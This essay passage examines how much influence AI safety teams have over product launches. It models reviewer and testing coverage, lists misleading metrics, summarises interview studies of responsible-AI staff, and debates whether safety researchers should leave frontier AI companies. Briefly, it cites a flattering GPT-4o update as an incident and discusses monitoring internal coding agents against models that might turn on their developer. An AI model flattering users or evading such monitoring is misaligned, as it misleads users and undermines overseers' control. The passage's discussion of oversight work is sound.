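The twelve reviewers hear of only 60% of the launches, because some product teams avoid a review that can block a launch. They find half of the problems, because they rely heavily on what product teams tell them. A launch can't go ahead until somebody deals with their findings, so 70% of the findings lead to a change. Executives overrule the rest.

Product teams use the twelve tool builders' tests for almost every launch because the tests save them work. The tests catch known faults but miss new ones. Product teams can ship despite a bad result, and they usually do.

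In the mixed team, coverage is slightly lower than with tools alone, because a few product teams stop using the tests once reviewers can see the results. Six people build fewer tests than twelve, but the reviewers catch some of what the tests miss. The reviewers have less time to argue each case with executives than a full review team would, so their findings have a bit less effect.

The mix is the best option only if half a team can do each job properly. Six builders might struggle to maintain their software while six reviewers fall behind. If detection dropped below about 39%, the mixed team would influence fewer launches than twelve reviewers. The gate's lead over the tools is even less secure, since it disappears if product teams act on 37% of the test results instead of 30%.

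The calculation also leaves out problems that a good default prevents before anyone has to find them. If the twelve builders prevented a fifth of the problems this way and handled the rest as before, they would deal with about 34 of the 100, well more than the gate would. The mixed team's builders would prevent some too.

Severe problems need a separate calculation, because a product team may gladly fix a small fault that a test finds but ignore one that would cancel its launch. If product teams act on only 5% of test results that reveal severe problems, the tools-only strategy influences about 3 in 100 launches with such problems.

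No lead will know these rates exactly, but rough guesses can still show which one to improve. The tools-only team would influence almost six more launches if it raised its effect from 30% to 40%, but fewer than one more if it reached perfect coverage. It would therefore gain more from winning over an executive than from signing up the last few product teams.

### How measures of influence mislead

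| Measure | Encouraging result | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launches changed or stopped | The team changes many | Reviewers count trivial changes, or ones the product team had already planned |
| Time to decision | Waits get shorter | Reviewers are reading less, or the average hides a few very long waits |
| Tool adoption | More teams run the tests | Teams run the tests and ignore the results |
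| Overruled recommendations | Executives reject few | Reviewers recommend only what they expect executives to accept |
| Incidents the review should have caught | There are few | Severe harms are rare anyway, or nobody is looking |

Tool adoption and time to decision are the easiest measures to track, but they show the least about whether anyone made a different decision. For each launch that changed, the safety team can record how serious the faults were and ask the product manager whether the product team would have fixed them anyway.

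Incidents are most useful when staff trace each one to the factor that failed. The GPT-4 trial in India was a failure of coverage because it went unreviewed. Testers' unease about the flattering GPT-4o update had no effect. If four of a company's five incidents came from launches the safety team didn't know about, better tests won't help much.

A safety team that never refuses a launch may have taught product teams to design safely, or it may be approving everything. The number of reviews helps distinguish the two. If one launch in ten arrives with a problem that should stop it, and reviewers find half of those problems, the chance of no refusals is 36% after 20 reviews but less than 5% after 60. A team that has done 60 reviews without a refusal should therefore have someone else, who doesn't know the original decisions, re-examine a sample of its approvals.

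A team that often says no may be failing too. If it refuses 40% of launches, product teams are spending months on work they can't ship, and they probably learned the safety requirements too late. Some will start to avoid the review, and executives who hear frequent appeals will get used to granting them. The lead should check whether different reviewers would refuse the same launches, and whether most refusals are for the same few reasons that the team could have explained at the planning stage.

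Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Most said they lacked measures that captured what their work achieved, and some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none. Staff in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, even though a protection that prevents harm may not improve any of these.

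### What gained responsible AI staff a hearing

The best field studies of such staff mostly cover people who worked on fairness and broader ethics, not catastrophic risk. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd talked to people in the technology industry who were trying to bring ethics into their companies. They call these people "ethics owners", because in companies the person who "owns" a project is responsible for it, often across several divisions. They concluded that the industry's older beliefs in talented individuals, technical fixes and free markets could absorb the commitment to ethics.

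Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019. More than half worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did this work outside their official jobs. Several said colleagues listened to them because they were senior. A data scientist without that seniority saw ethical problems but couldn't get managers to engage with the responsible AI team.

Some interviewees also got colleagues' attention by raising the risk of bad publicity. They asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. These tactics can work without formal authority, but they favour problems that make good headlines. At a workshop on the early findings, several groups wanted a veto that other considerations couldn't override and that applied to whether a company should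 build an AI system at all.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had done ethics work at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry events in 2022. Product teams were usually friendly, but the ethics staff lost arguments when a fix would delay a launch. One former engineer said no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product.

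The demand for numbers was another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing its spread. He never saw anyone find it. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ethics staff without formal authority depend on personal relationships, so they can lose much of their influence in each reorganisation.

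It helped to join a project at the design stage, build tools that took little effort to use, and find out whose opinion carried weight in a product team. One interviewee avoided words such as "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. That is a good way to get invited to a first meeting. But some protections make a product less popular, and these will be harder to argue for if a safety researcher has only talked about better products.

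Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about these teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a safety lead could ask 50 product managers the same question in an afternoon.

Both interview studies rely on what staff said about themselves, and neither measured whether products became safer. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements, so the people with the worst experiences may be missing. Safety staff at today's leading AI developers also have advantages that most of these interviewees lacked, including published safety frameworks and their own test results.

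Evidence from those developers in 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from individuals who joined, left or lost their jobs. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, write that one of them, Jasmine Wang, coined the term "pacing", and that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI has since used the word in the title of its rules on managing development. This doesn't show whether the petition changed the company's policy, but it is harder for a company to ignore or fire hundreds of employees than one researcher.

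### Should safety staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks safety staff should stop trying to change frontier AI companies from within. In his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he argues that safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He says he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asks staff to consider whether they are doing the same.

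Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the answer, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Even so, the motivated reasoning he describes is hard to rule out from inside a company, because safety staff have to judge their own influence while their salary depends on staying.

Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. He described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. But *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. They could still speak publicly while working there, though that is different from changing what the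 company builds.

People who leave an AI company can still work on safety from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the outside evaluator. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, and that politicians are unlikely to restrain the companies while only insiders can see what is happening. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. But an outside evaluator will find it harder to get useful access if nobody inside the company argues for it.

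Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to control untrustworthy AI at Redwood Research, describes the opposite case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a careless AI company in a great hurry, where only ten employees take seriously the danger that its models will turn against it. They have little influence, so every protection has to use few resources and barely affect anyone else's work. The company will remove any that slows colleagues down. The ten could still monitor models, gather evidence of danger and do research, and outsiders could help by designing methods that ten people can run. Shlegeris thinks ten such people are much better than none.

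Several readers found this too optimistic. One with experience at Google replied that almost anything useful affects other people's work, because even getting information means bothering busy people. Shlegeris had imagined the ten controlling 3% of the company's computing power, but this reader thought 0.3% more likely, since the ten would be about 1% of the research staff and their work would matter less to the company than other research. Other readers worried that the company might keep its teams too separate for the ten to learn what was going on, or stop hiring people like them.

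The critic allowed one plausible exception, checking records of internal AI use after the fact. OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents before the Hugging Face break-in, so a company can adopt such a measure without a public disaster to prompt it. But OpenAI had many more than ten people working on safety, and it adopted far more disruptive controls only after the break-in, which supports the critics' view of what insiders can achieve in ordinary times.

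How much one more person adds depends heavily on who is already there. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, but says this advice doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would put protections in place. By that reasoning, Bengio's advice is more persuasive for a researcher on a large safety team than for one of the last ten safety researchers at a careless company.

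Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, even though he thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that someone's own work at a company can do good even if the company as a whole does harm. As a precaution, he agreed with Anthropic before joining that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his work there. He also intends to manage his finances so that he can leave comfortably, and would treat growing limits on his writing as a strong reason to go.

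Individual decisions like his can still add up to a poor division of effort. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, distinguishes building trust with insiders from putting public pressure on a company, and thinks a mix of the two is best. He thinks funding and status draw too many people towards the companies, and that junior researchers become reluctant to criticise a possible employer. If he's right, the case for staying may sound stronger than it is, because the people making it have more to gain.

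According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a practical advantage of staying is that an insider's managers have the job of persuading colleagues to use the research, while an outsider has to find someone willing to do that. The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* calls the choice "complicated" because some of these jobs may be a person's best chance to do good, while others may be extremely harmful.

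A safety team's record on launches isn't enough to show that its influence is real. The team might change a third of the company's risky launches while its tools help the company train more powerful models sooner, and Bengio is mainly worried about the race to build those models. Staff should therefore also ask whether the company has ever slowed its research because of something they found, and how long the slowdown lasted.

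Before they have a salary and shares to lose, people joining a safety team should decide what would make them quit. A researcher might write down that they will quit if executives twice ignore a warning about a severe danger, or forbid them to discuss it with the board. They could give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI and ask the friend to read it back once a year.
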